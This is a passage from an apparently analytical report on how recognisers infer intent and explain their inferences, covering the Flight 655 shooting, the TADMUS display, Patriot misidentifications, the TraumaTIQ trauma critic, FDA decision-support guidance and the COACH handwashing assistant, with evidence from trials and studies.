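An account of the evidence about Flight 655 could have changed Rogers's estimate of the danger, but he would still have had to decide how sure he needed to be, given the risks of acting or waiting. His defensive missiles became less effective when a target came within ten miles. A year earlier, the captain of USS Stark had held his fire against an approaching Iraqi aircraft, which then attacked his ship and killed dozens of sailors.

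### What the investigation can prove

The recordings establish what the aircraft did, but they provide much less evidence of why the crew got it wrong. Investigators could not recover data from the consoles of Rogers and his two senior advisers, so they could not determine what those officers had on their screens. Fogarty's list of recorded radio and voice circuits also omits the internal circuit on which the coordinator reported the descent. The investigators had to rely on people's memories of what was on those screens and what was said on that circuit.

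The crew's memories were unreliable. Several members remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet, an altitude it passed through about 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

The report offers more than one explanation for the false descent. A psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings ended, suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which the coordinator, once he believed he was watching an attack, unconsciously distorted new information to fit. Fogarty also thought the coordinator might have read out the distance, which was falling, and that others might have mistaken it for the altitude.

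Another possibility is that the crew mixed up track numbers. The airliner was track 4474 until the Vincennes adopted the Sides's number for it, 4131. About three minutes later, a British ship used 4474 for a strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone on the Vincennes who then looked up the old number would have seen a speed of about 448 knots, close to the 445 that a crew member recalled for the airliner. Fogarty ruled out a crossover between tracks in the data link, but somebody could still have entered the old number.

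Senior officers also disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crowe thought it unlikely that this one report had settled the decision to fire, while General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, wrote that it "may have been pivotal". The inquiry can't resolve the disagreement, because nobody can test whether the crew would still have fired with the correct altitude. The inquiry was also not fully independent, since Fogarty worked for Crist, whose task force in the Gulf had approved the decision.

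Early accounts are even weaker evidence. Crowe first announced that the plane was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal corridor, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. An analyst who relied on that account would have tried to explain a dive that did not happen.

An investigation of one disaster also can't show how common the crew's mistakes were. In the month before the shooting, American ships in the region issued 150 challenges to aircraft, only two of them to airliners. Crews may have misread altitudes or codes on some of those occasions without firing. To find out whether a better display would reduce such mistakes, the Navy needed to compare crews with and without one.

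### The TADMUS display

Fogarty recommended research on how stress affects the crews of modern warships. The Navy then set up the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme in response to both the Stark and Vincennes incidents. Its designers therefore had to help crews recognise real attacks and avoid reacting to attacks that weren't happening.

Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, explain why it is difficult to work out an aircraft's identity and intent. A crew with complete information would use about twelve variables, and two or three of them are rarely enough. For example, crews generally consider an aircraft above 20,000 feet harmless and one below 10,000 feet more of a potential threat, but many aircraft fly in between, as Flight 655 did for its last two minutes.

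In the programme's early simulator tests, experienced officers made mistakes much like those on the Vincennes. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that the officers confused track numbers, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and kept to their first assessment of a threat whatever they learned later. The researchers also cite an analysis of how officers assess a situation. In 87 per cent of cases, officers compared what they saw with patterns they knew, and in 12 per cent they constructed a story to explain it.

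Morrison and colleagues designed a display to support both ways of thinking. To help officers recognise patterns, it plotted each aircraft's altitude and distance over time, with an arrow showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. To help them build and test stories, a panel called Basis for Assessment listed the evidence for and against the system's current assessment, what was still unknown, and the assumptions needed to accept that assessment.

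The assumptions are the most original part. To treat an aircraft as a threat, for instance, an officer might have to assume it was carrying a weapon. Seeing this assumption written down could prompt the officer to send a friendly aircraft to look. XGR's explanations don't list the assumptions behind an inferred goal or suggest how to test them.

Officers could also explore other assessments and see how well the evidence fitted each one. This resembles evaluative AI, which Miller proposed decades later, except that the Navy's system also displayed its own assessment.

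Eight expert teams, each led by a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, tested an earlier version in a simulator. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions with many ambiguous aircraft and little time. Each team completed two scenarios with its usual equipment and two with the prototype added.

| Measure | Result with the prototype |
|---|---|
| Critical contacts identified early and midway through a scenario | More (p < 0.05) |
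| Critical contacts identified late in a scenario | About the same |
| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | More (p < 0.05) |
| Warnings issued and aircraft targeted with radar | No difference |
| Messages exchanging basic sensor data | Fewer (p < 0.05) |
| Share of messages about critical contacts | No significant difference |

These results are more relevant to control rooms than results from paid online participants, because the officers were experts doing a version of their own job. They suggest that the display helped crews notice important aircraft sooner and spend less time asking one another for basic facts.

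However, these results don't show whether the display would prevent another Flight 655. Morrison and colleagues report that teams took more defensive action against real threats, which is what the Stark failed to do, but not how often they fired on neutral aircraft. Without that false alarm rate, the teams may just have become readier to act. They issued no more warnings than before, which is some evidence against this. Officers rated the Basis for Assessment panel highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, but such ratings have often been a poor guide to performance.

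The experiment also can't show whether the evidence panel caused the improvement. The researchers lacked the resources to test each part of the display separately, and officers mostly used parts other than the panel, such as the altitude plot and the summary of each aircraft's data. Morrison and colleagues recommend the panel for ambiguous cases when there is time to read it. Rogers had less than four minutes between first hearing of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time on the gunboats.

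With only eight teams, even the significant results are uncertain. The test for the drop in sensor messages (t = 2.16) has 15 degrees of freedom, which suggests the researchers counted each team twice. With eight independent pairs, the same t would give a p-value of about 0.07. The abstract also mentions greater confidence and lower workload, but the results section contains no direct measure of either.

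The researchers used the officers' comments to revise the display. They linked it to the map and dropped a module that compared each aircraft with templates of known threats, because officers disliked it and did not use it as intended. Later, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith set out plans to study the display together with training for the whole team. Studying both makes sense given what happened on the Vincennes, where the adviser trusted a colleague's report even though he had the right altitude in front of him.

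### The Patriot losses of 2003

The crew of the Vincennes overlooked correct data from a machine, whereas operators of the American Patriot air-defence system accepted its mistakes during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

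The British inquiry into the Tornado found that the system's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and that the battery had received no friendly identification signal from the jet. The operators had about a minute to decide, and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also criticised the Patriot's largely automatic operation and the training of its operators to trust the software.

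An accurate explanation might have been that the object was flying towards the battery on a path that fitted a missile and was not identifying itself as friendly. This would have helped only an operator who knew that jets returning to base could match the criteria and that identification equipment sometimes fails. Warning operators in training about the classifier's false alarms would probably have been more useful than displaying a reason during that minute.

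### Evidence that an attacker can fake

Deception makes military intent harder to infer than the intent of a resident or a driver. Hutchins and colleagues mention pilots who jam radar. Fogarty records that Iranian military aircraft sometimes followed commercial routes and used every kind of transponder code, and that Iraqi aircraft flew along civil airways on their way to attack ships.

The possibility of deception reduces the weight of innocent-looking behaviour. If 95 per cent of airliners follow an airway but only 10 per cent of attackers do, an airliner is 9.5 times as likely as an attacker to be in the airway, which is a weight of evidence of 2.25. If half of all attackers then start using airways as a disguise, while the other half behave as before, the share of attackers in airways rises to 55 per cent and the weight drops to 0.55. A recogniser that ignored deception would give the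 observation about four times the correct weight.

Too much suspicion is also dangerous. In its orders for the Gulf, the Navy warned that the most serious threat was a suicide attack, probably by a craft that seemed to be operating normally until the last moment. Normal behaviour would not reassure a crew who took this warning to its extreme, and no evidence against an attack could change their minds.

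Crews can give more weight to behaviour that an attacker can't copy without making the attack harder. An attacker can very easily send a civilian code, but staying at high altitude makes many attacks on a ship more difficult. Fogarty considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft was not hostile, and recommended that airliners climb to at least 25,000 feet before crossing the Gulf. A recogniser's explanation could similarly mark which observations would be easy to fake.

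### Newer systems and rules on traceability

Some newer military projects give part of this work to software. In 2018 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced COMPASS, a programme to clarify an adversary's intentions by observing how it responds to different actions. Thunderforge, which the US Defense Department announced in March 2025, uses AI agents to help staff draft military plans and test them in simulations. Such simulations depend on assumptions about what an opponent will do, so planners need to be able to see and change those assumptions. In the same year, NATO bought the Maven Smart System from the software company Palantir to combine intelligence and support targeting and planning. A system that is good at finding targets may not be good at inferring what an adversary intends to do.

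The EU AI Act excludes purely military systems, but armed forces have adopted their own principles. In 2020 the US Defense Department adopted five, including that AI should be "traceable", meaning that relevant staff should understand the technology and that its methods, data sources and documentation should be open to audit. NATO's 2021 strategy includes a similar principle of "explainability and traceability". Neither principle specifically requires a system to give its user a reason for each inference. A military recogniser could therefore keep excellent records for an inquiry without giving an officer anything to check before firing.

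Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn from such records. In the published report on Flight 655, Crist orders a correction to the rule that labelled every aircraft from Iran as an assumed enemy. He then discusses the Navy's criteria for identifying an aircraft as commercial, but a censor has blacked out most of that passage, so readers can't tell from it whether Flight 655 met those criteria.

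## Trials and studies in medical support

In a hospital, the person whose goal a recogniser infers can work alongside it and correct it at once, whereas a warship's crew may get no answer when they ask a pilot what he is doing. In the 1990s, researchers in Philadelphia built a recogniser called TraumaTIQ to work with doctors treating gunshot and stab wounds. It inferred the goals behind a doctor's orders and commented when the orders seemed mistaken.

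### How TraumaTIQ inferred a doctor's goals

TraumaTIQ was an addition to TraumAID, an expert system that worked out its own treatment plan for each patient. The designers first wanted TraumAID to advise doctors on what to do next. But in an early pilot study, doctors disliked being shown its whole plan, as Gertner, Webber and Clarke report in *Upholding the Maxim of Relevance during Patient-Centered Activities*. The plan often matched what the doctors already intended, and they found it hard to tell which part needed their attention. The designers therefore decided to have the system check doctors' orders instead.

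A nurse who was already recording the case typed in each finding and each order. An order reveals what a doctor means to do while there is still time to cancel it. Gertner and Webber (1996), in *Reasoning about plans for effective communication of decision support*, describe how TraumaTIQ looked for the goal behind it:

1. It listed every goal that the ordered action could serve.
2. It kept the goals most relevant to this patient. Goals that TraumAID was itself pursuing came first, followed by goals that a pending test might make relevant, and then goals that the team had already dealt with or ruled out.
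3. If an action could serve a goal through several procedures, it preferred the procedure whose other steps the doctor had also ordered.
4. If only irrelevant goals remained and there was more than one, it left the goal blank.

TraumaTIQ assumed that a trained doctor probably wanted what the patient needed, which Gertner and Webber call giving the doctor the "benefit of the doubt". Mirroring instead treats every goal as equally likely at the start.

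Suppose a patient has a gunshot wound to the abdomen, blood in the urine and no feeling in either leg. The bullet may have damaged a kidney and broken a vertebra. The doctor orders an X-ray, which can show a broken vertebra but not a kidney injury, so TraumaTIQ infers that the doctor is checking the spine. It then suggests a CT scan instead, because one scan can check for both injuries. For a patient who needs only the spine checked, it would suggest replacing a CT scan with the cheaper and quicker X-ray. A program that only compared lists of actions could detect that the doctor's order differed from its own plan, but not whether the order would serve the same purpose.

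TraumaTIQ also had rules for when not to comment. It did not comment on an unnecessary chest X-ray, but it did comment on an unnecessary operation to open the abdomen. If the doctor had not yet addressed a goal, it commented only after about a tenth of the time for safely addressing that goal had passed.

### A missing goal in a real case

Gertner's (1996) doctoral dissertation, *Critiquing*, works through the record of a patient with a stab wound just below the breastbone. The doctor ordered a tube through the nose to draw out the stomach's contents. TraumaTIQ had only one possible goal for this action, checking for an injury to the oesophagus. It found nothing to suggest such an injury, so it criticised the order.

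Doctors also often empty the stomach to prepare for a peritoneal lavage, which means washing out the abdomen to look for signs of injury. This doctor ordered a lavage soon afterwards. TraumAID's designers had left out the goal of preparing for a lavage because they considered the preparation unnecessary, so TraumaTIQ had probably criticised the doctor for pursuing a goal the doctor never had.

The true goal was missing from the list, as it was for the driver bound for the school, but here the doctor reading the critique knows that goal and can see at once that the system has inferred the wrong one. The false alarm still takes the doctor's attention while they are treating someone who may be bleeding to death.

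TraumaTIQ often failed to find the doctor's goal. Gertner and Webber ran it on the records of 97 real cases containing 584 actions. TraumAID's plan included 350 of these actions, and for those TraumaTIQ assumed that the doctor had the same reason as in the plan. The table shows the results for the other 234.

| Goal that TraumaTIQ found | Actions |
|---|---|
| A goal TraumAID was pursuing by other means | 15 |
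| A goal that might become relevant later | 69 |
| Neither | 150 |

The paper gives the last figure as 148, but its other figures imply 150. TraumaTIQ inferred a plausible goal only 36 per cent of the time when the doctor and the program disagreed, which is when an inferred goal is most useful. Some of these failures may not have been errors, since a doctor can order a broad test without a specific goal in mind. The records did not include the doctors' own accounts of their goals, so the researchers could not check whether the plausible goals were correct.

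### TraumaTIQ's critiques and experts' comments

Gertner compared TraumaTIQ's critiques of 97 cases with the mistakes that three trauma experts had noted when they reviewed the same cases for an earlier study. TraumaTIQ reproduced 48.3 per cent of the comments that only one expert had made and 70.3 per cent of those that at least two had made. Clinicians never rated TraumaTIQ's comments directly.

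The second percentage represents 26 of 37 comments. In seven of the 11 that TraumaTIQ missed, TraumAID recommended more tests or checks before an operation, whereas the experts wanted to act sooner. Gertner treated these as differences in philosophy and left TraumAID's reasoning unchanged.

These figures measure how many of the experts' comments TraumaTIQ reproduced. It also often criticised things that none of the experts had mentioned. Some of those critiques may have been sound, because the experts were mainly asked to rate each case as a whole and noted individual mistakes only sporadically. The comparison therefore doesn't provide a false alarm rate, which a busy trauma team would most need to know.

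The doctors also received more critiques at a time than the designers intended. In *Integrating Text Plans for Conciseness and Coherence*, Harvey and Carberry analysed 5,361 critiques in 753 sets, an average of seven per set. Some overlapped and others conflicted. For example, one critique recommended examining a wound directly instead of doing a lavage, while another in the same set reminded the doctor to check for surgical scars before doing the lavage. Harvey and Carberry wrote a program to merge such comments into a single message.

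Gertner, Webber and colleagues (1997) conclude in *On-line assurance in the initial definitive management of multiple trauma* that a system can produce commentary comparable to that of human experts. The test used old records, so it cannot show whether a doctor would heed the commentary. Gertner planned a field test to compare critiques with a display of TraumAID's plan, and critiques spoken aloud with critiques passed on by the nurse.

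TraumaFlow, a later system, makes recommendations based on guidelines and does not infer the doctor's goals. *Clinical evaluation of a computer-assisted decision support and documentation system* reports that TraumaFlow influenced or contradicted 74 clinical actions during 30 real resuscitations. The teams neither carried out nor discussed 47 per cent of its recommendations, and the researchers considered 16 per cent inappropriate. The advice that teams most often passed over was to give tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, to patients who might have needed it, so the unused advice was not necessarily wrong.

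### Suicidal intent

Software that screens for suicide risk uses medical records or what people write. Models that use records mostly estimate the chance of a future suicide attempt rather than infer what a patient intends now. A patient with many risk factors may have no wish to die, while someone with few may be planning to attempt suicide that night.

In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (2025), Colin Walsh and colleagues tested a model that uses patient records to estimate suicide risk in three neurology clinics. When the model flagged a patient, the researchers randomly assigned the doctor to see either an alert that interrupted their work or a passive notice in the patient's chart. Doctors decided to screen the patient in person after 42 per cent of the interrupting alerts but only 4 per cent of the passive notices. The trial compared ways of delivering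 a warning and did not test explanations, but if most doctors didn't look at the passive notice, they would also have missed any explanation in it. The researchers found no recorded suicidal thoughts or attempts in either group over the next 30 days, so the trial cannot show whether the alerts prevented harm.

Messages can provide more direct evidence of intent. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of these users and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. Out of a million users, it would correctly flag 1,350 and wrongly flag 9,985, so only 12 per cent of its alerts would be right. Each alert would still have a very strong weight of evidence, 4.5 (the natural logarithm of 90). An explanation that presented this weight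 without the base rate would make an alert that is probably false look almost certainly correct.

A missed case can end in death, while a false alarm can lead to an unwanted police visit or a hospital stay and may make the person unwilling to confide in anyone again. A clinician can see an explanation in time if there is an appointment or phone call before anyone acts. The most useful explanation would probably quote the message that triggered the alert, since a clinician can recognise a joke or a song lyric and ask the person directly. A list of old diagnoses gives the clinician much less to check, although it may still be a good reason to ask.

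### Surgical steps and prosthetic limbs

Other medical recognisers predict what a surgeon will do next. Maxence Boels and colleagues' *SWAG* (2025) uses video of an operation to forecast its later phases. Hospitals could use such forecasts to get instruments ready or to call the next patient. A wrong forecast may waste only a few minutes. The harm would be far greater if a robotic assistant moved an instrument inside the patient because of a wrong inference.

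A surgeon already knows her next step, so she has little use for an explanation of why the system predicted it, and reading one would take her attention off the patient. It would be quicker for the system to display the predicted step and let her correct it aloud. The explanation would be more useful afterwards, to engineers or to someone investigating an injury.

A powered artificial leg has to infer quickly whether its wearer means to walk on level ground, climb stairs or go down a ramp, because each requires the knee and ankle to move differently. In *Intuitive Control of a Powered Prosthetic Leg During Ambulation* (2015), Levi Hargrove and colleagues tested two ways of doing this with seven people who had lost a leg at or above the knee. Using only sensors in the leg, the recogniser's error rate was 14.1 per cent. Adding electrical signals from the thigh muscles and information from earlier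 in the stride reduced the rate to 7.9 per cent.

A wrong inference about what the wearer of a prosthetic leg intends can make them stumble or fall. The wearer cannot read an explanation mid-step, and does not need one to detect the error because they know what they intended. An explanation might still help the specialist who adjusts the leg, for example by showing that errors on stairs began when one muscle sensor lost contact with the skin. The wearer's safety depends on the recogniser's accuracy and on how the leg behaves when the recogniser's confidence is low.

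### Trials of explanations with clinicians

The best trials of explanations in medicine involve systems that diagnose illness or recommend treatment rather than infer anyone's goals. These trials are still relevant because a clinician using such a system, like the user of a goal recogniser, must decide whether to accept a conclusion that may be wrong.

In an early study, *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2015), Adrian Bussone, Simone Stumpf and Dympna O'Sullivan watched healthcare professionals use a prototype to diagnose fictional patients with balance disorders. Fuller explanations of the facts behind a diagnosis increased trust but led to overreliance on the system. Briefer explanations made participants doubt the system and rely too much on their own judgement. The study was small and exploratory, so it is better evidence that both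 problems can occur than of how often they do.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran a much larger test, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They asked 457 hospital clinicians in the United States to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions and chest X-rays. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician saw some cases without AI, some with a standard model's predictions, and some with predictions from a deliberately biased model. One biased model tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations in the form of heat maps highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

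Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0 per cent accurate. The table shows how that changed, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model harmed clinicians' performance much more than the standard model helped it, and the heat maps did not reliably prevent that harm. They reduced it by 2.3 points, with an uncertainty range from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The trial therefore doesn't rule out a useful benefit, but even a 7.2-point improvement would have left clinicians doing worse than with no AI.

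The result may not apply to every kind of explanation. A heat map shows which parts of an image affected a model's output, but not how. About two thirds of the clinicians also did not know that AI models could be systematically biased. An explanation such as "She walked past the bathroom" is much easier to interpret than a heat map, although it doesn't prove that the resident is leaving.

In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Drew Prinster and colleagues tested two kinds of explanation on 220 doctors, 132 of them radiologists. Each doctor read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system. Local explanations marked the relevant part of the patient's X-ray, while global ones compared the X-ray with typical images from other patients. When the advice was right, doctors were correct 92.8 per cent of the time with local explanations and 85.3 per cent with global ones. When it was wrong, the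 figures were 23.6 and 26.1 per cent. Compared with global explanations, local ones therefore helped doctors accept good advice but not reject bad advice. The fullest explanations in the ship experiment had a similar effect. Every doctor received one of the two kinds, so the trial did not test how doctors would have done without an explanation.

More recent studies also suggest that explanations change how far clinicians follow advice. Sujeong Hur and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour*, asked 63 doctors how much blood to order before operations. They measured how far each doctor moved towards the system's recommendation, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The average was 0.50 with the recommendation alone, 0.61 with a chart of the factors behind it, and 0.73 with the chart and a written clinical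 explanation. Trust rose in the same order. Moving towards a recommendation improves the decision only if the recommendation is better than the doctor's first answer.

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson et al., 2025), ten sonographers estimated the age of a foetus from ultrasound images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw a model's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw an explanation. The second drop was not significant, and some sonographers did worse with explanations than without, even though the average error fell. Most of the improvement came from the model's estimate, which is consistent with the small benefit of explanations in the pooled results from other kinds of decision aid.

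Training clinicians about AI may not be enough either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a course on using AI that covered checking its output. Both groups could consult a language model's advice on six cases, but for one group the researchers had planted errors in three. That group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the group with sound advice. The trial did not compare different explanations, but it does show that doctors who know they should check a fluent answer can still be misled by it.

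### The FDA's test of independent review

Under American law, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the software must be intended to let a healthcare professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January. If software fails any criterion, the FDA can regulate it as a device.

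To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers provide:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is meant for
- the medical information it uses, and how good that information has to be
- a plain-language account of how the algorithm works, what data it relies on and how well it did in clinical studies
- the relevant facts about the individual patient, including anything missing or unexpected in the data

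The guidance also advises developers to put the most important information first, to avoid overloading the reader. In one of its examples, a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram fails the test because doctors can't find out which facts from the patient's record it considered, whether its test data were independent of its training data, or which variables most influenced its suggestions.

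The FDA's list requires more than a reason for each conclusion. XGR's explanations would cover part of the last item, but they don't include the recogniser's track record or flag missing observations. The list combines explanation with the evidence of reliability that London considers sufficient on its own.

The FDA considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to fail the fourth criterion, however clearly it explains its advice, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for that advice. It also says that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. An alarm for sepsis or stroke therefore counts as a device, and TraumaTIQ would almost certainly count as one today.

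The limit covers more than split-second decisions. In a public briefing in March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA officials said that software predicting a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours fails the fourth criterion. But the guidance treats estimates of the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant as suitable for planning. A model that estimates the risk of a suicide attempt over the next month falls between these examples, so it is less clear whether it meets the criterion.

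Other criteria would exclude many medical recognisers regardless of their explanations. Software that analyses a continuous signal, such as the muscle activity that controls an artificial leg, fails the first criterion. Software that makes medical recommendations to patients or caregivers fails the third, which covers only recommendations to healthcare professionals. In an American care home, the same medical alert might therefore meet the third criterion if it went to a nurse but not if it went to an untrained night carer.

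The guidance is not binding, and developers may use other methods to enable independent review. It notes that some may need to test whether users can understand the information, but it does not call for evidence that clinicians reject wrong recommendations. The model in Jabbour and colleagues' trial would be a device in any case, because it analysed X-rays, but the trial shows why this omission matters. Clinicians had an explanation to review and still made errors by following a biased model. A stricter test would mix wrong recommendations with right ones and count how many of each the clinicians accepted.

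## Field studies and interviews in social care

In its fourth criterion, the FDA assumes that a trained professional will read the software's explanations. In social care, the reader may be a daughter using a phone app or a care worker on a short visit, and the person being monitored may be unable to follow any explanation.

### What home monitoring systems infer

Most systems in people's homes use sensors on doors, cupboards, beds and appliances to infer what someone is doing, such as cooking or sleeping, which is called activity recognition. The carer usually has to work out the person's goal. For example, a system may report that a resident has opened the front door at three in the morning, but the carer has to decide whether she is leaving or letting the cat in.

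To prompt someone with dementia at the right moment, a system has to work out which step of a task the person is attempting. To warn a carer that the person is about to leave the house, it has to recognise their preparations, because a warning when the door opens may be too late.

Councils often use sensors to look for changes of routine. UKAuthority's *Reading council deploys machine learning sensors for social care* describes a pilot in which software learns a person's usual pattern of movement, meals, bathroom visits and night-time activity, and flags changes. Suppose a woman normally gets up twice a night, but for a week she gets up four times. The software can flag this as unusual for her, but it can't identify the cause, which could be an infection, a heatwave or drinking tea late in the evening.

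Camden Council notes in a data protection assessment for its pilot that visiting relatives can trigger door sensors and that a light sensor may only indicate a cloudy day. The council planned to use the reports before recommending changes to people's care packages, so someone could lose part of their care because of a misreading.

### The COACH handwashing assistant

COACH, developed by researchers in Canada and Scotland, prompts people with dementia as they wash their hands. A caregiver has just asked them to do so, so the system takes the goal for granted and infers how far they have got. Hoey, Poupart and colleagues (2009), in *Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia Using Video*, describe how it works:

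1. Software tracks the person's hands and the towel through a camera above the sink, and reports whether the hands are at the soap, taps, water or towel.
2. COACH updates the probability of each of eight stages of the task. The stages differ in whether the hands are dirty, soapy or clean, whether they are wet, and whether the water is on. It also estimates whether the person is aware of what they are doing and what kind of prompt they respond to.
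3. It then waits, gives a prompt or calls the caregiver. A prompt can be a brief instruction, a more detailed one, or a detailed one with a video.
4. It watches what the person does next and updates its estimates.

The designers gave COACH a large reward for a finished handwash and a cost for each prompt, with a higher cost for more detailed prompts because these may make people feel less independent. A simplified version of the choice is to prompt when

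p × B > (1 − p) × C

where p is the probability that the person is stuck, B is the benefit of helping someone who is stuck, and C is the harm of a needless prompt. If B is twice C, the system should prompt once p exceeds one third. The real calculation also looks ahead, since waiting a few seconds may make the situation clearer.

In one session, a woman with moderate dementia turned on the tap, rinsed her hands and began drying them without using soap. COACH could not determine whether the water was on, but it assigned a fairly high probability to her having lost track of the task. After 31 seconds it prompted her to use the soap, and after 49 it played a video. She did not respond, so it called the caregiver. The caregiver pointed to the soap, and the woman used it.

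By then, COACH had estimated that she was unaware of what she was doing and would not respond to prompts. But *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* (Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues, 2008) reports that she often answered its soap prompts with "No thank you, I don't want to". She may have known what she was doing and wanted to wash without soap. COACH had no category for refusal, so it treated a different goal as a lack of awareness.

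Such a mistake could also affect her outside the washroom, because COACH keeps a running estimate of each person's level of dementia, which Hoey and colleagues suggest reporting to carers. They stress that the estimate measures only how independently someone washes their hands, but a carer could easily take it for a diagnosis.

### The handwashing trial

Mihailidis and colleagues tested COACH for eight weeks with six residents of a long-term care home in Toronto, five with moderate dementia and one with severe dementia. Each washed their hands once every weekday. A caregiver helped them for the first two weeks and COACH helped them for the next two, and then the researchers repeated both phases.

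With COACH, the five people with moderate dementia needed the caregiver's help about 0.7 times per handwash on average, down from 1.7. Two of them accounted for more than 90% of the drop. Two others had needed almost no help without COACH, and the woman who declined soap needed about as much as before. The resident with severe dementia needed help about 15 times per handwash with or without COACH.

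The comparison also favoured COACH. In the phases without it, the caregiver stayed and prompted people whenever she saw fit, but once it was in use she waited outside unless it called her or she was worried about someone's wellbeing. Participants completed only 30 steps in response to COACH's prompts over the whole trial. Mihailidis and colleagues suggest that waiting may have helped, because people sometimes resumed the task after a pause longer than most caregivers would allow. If so, a caregiver told to wait might have done as well.

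The evidence is still limited. *Use of the physical environment to support everyday activities*, a systematic review, found only two studies of this kind of handwashing prompt, with eight and six participants.

### What wrong and missed prompts cost

The table shows how often COACH prompted people who did and did not need it.

| | COACH gave a prompt | COACH gave no prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The person had made an error | 147 | 18 |
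| The person had made no error | 152 | 433 |

Mihailidis and colleagues report that about 78 per cent of COACH's actions were correct, but that figure includes the 433 times it correctly did nothing. More than half of its prompts were wrong.

Of the 152 wrong prompts, 107 told people to use the soap, and 59 of those came after they had finished washing, mostly while they were drying their hands. The designers had made COACH's estimate drift slowly from "finished" back to "not washed" so that it could recover from wrongly marking the task as complete. As a result, COACH could tell people who dried their hands slowly to start again.

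Wrong prompts irritated and confused some participants. One woman would ask "What [did] I do?" and then tell COACH to shut up. She was asking for an explanation, but COACH's estimates appeared only as bar charts on a technician's computer in the next room.

People in this trial ignored most of COACH's prompts, whether right or wrong. Overreliance did the most harm to the man with the highest score on a test of cognitive ability, who was otherwise responding well and was the most likely to follow prompts. When he followed a wrong one, he often went back a step and became confused, and the caregiver had to give him more help than usual.

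After a missed prompt, people usually couldn't finish the task without the caregiver, although they tended to be less frustrated than after a wrong prompt. If a night alarm misses a resident with dementia leaving the building, she could come to serious harm, so its designers should accept more false alarms than COACH's designers would. But false alarms also affect her if each one brings a carer who makes her turn back on her way to the laundry room.

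A full answer to "why?" and "why not?" would probably make things worse for someone who has lost track while washing her hands. Many of COACH's prompts remind people of the goal ("you're washing your hands"), because participants in earlier studies had forgotten it and washed the towel or their face. The trial did not compare prompts with and without this reminder. A fuller explanation, such as "no soap yet, two prompts ignored", could help the caregiver when she arrives.

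### Explaining activity recognition at home

Most research on explaining home sensors has relied on the opinions of people who neither give nor receive care. DeXAR, one of the main systems, turns sensor data into images so that it can use methods designed to explain image recognition. It then turns the resulting heat maps into sentences. In the user study reported in *DeXAR* (Arrotta, Civitarese and Bettini, 2022), participants preferred explanations based on prototypes, which are typical examples that the system learns during training.

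In *Explainable Activity Recognition for Smart Home Systems*, Das, Nishimura and colleagues (2021) recruited 144 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to play the remote caregiver of "Pat", an older person with dementia. For each of Pat's activities, they compared five statements. One only named the activity ("The activity is 'bathing'"), and the other four added reasons, such as movement in the shower area.

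Participants preferred a statement with reasons 84 per cent of the time, only slightly more than the 80 per cent expected from random choice, because four of the five statements gave reasons. They chose the bare label 16 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 21 per cent for each kind of explanation.

The system had identified every activity correctly, so the study can't show whether explanations help a caregiver notice mistakes. Participants didn't know this, and some explanations made them doubt correct answers. One example was the explanation that Pat was cooking because the thermostat near the kitchen showed a high temperature and, five minutes later, the one near the bathroom showed a moderate temperature. Das and colleagues count this doubt as a harm. But if the system did rely on the bathroom thermostat, people had good reason to be suspicious, even though its answer happened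 to be right.

The researchers classed an explanation as accurate if it mentioned at least one sensor close to where the activity normally takes place. This measures whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful. SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs, passed this test 92 per cent of the time but took almost 12 minutes per explanation on the researchers' desktop computer. A simpler method took six seconds and passed 64 per cent of the time. Even if newer hardware is much faster, a carer deciding whether to go to the front door needs the explanation almost at once.

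### Explanations written by language models

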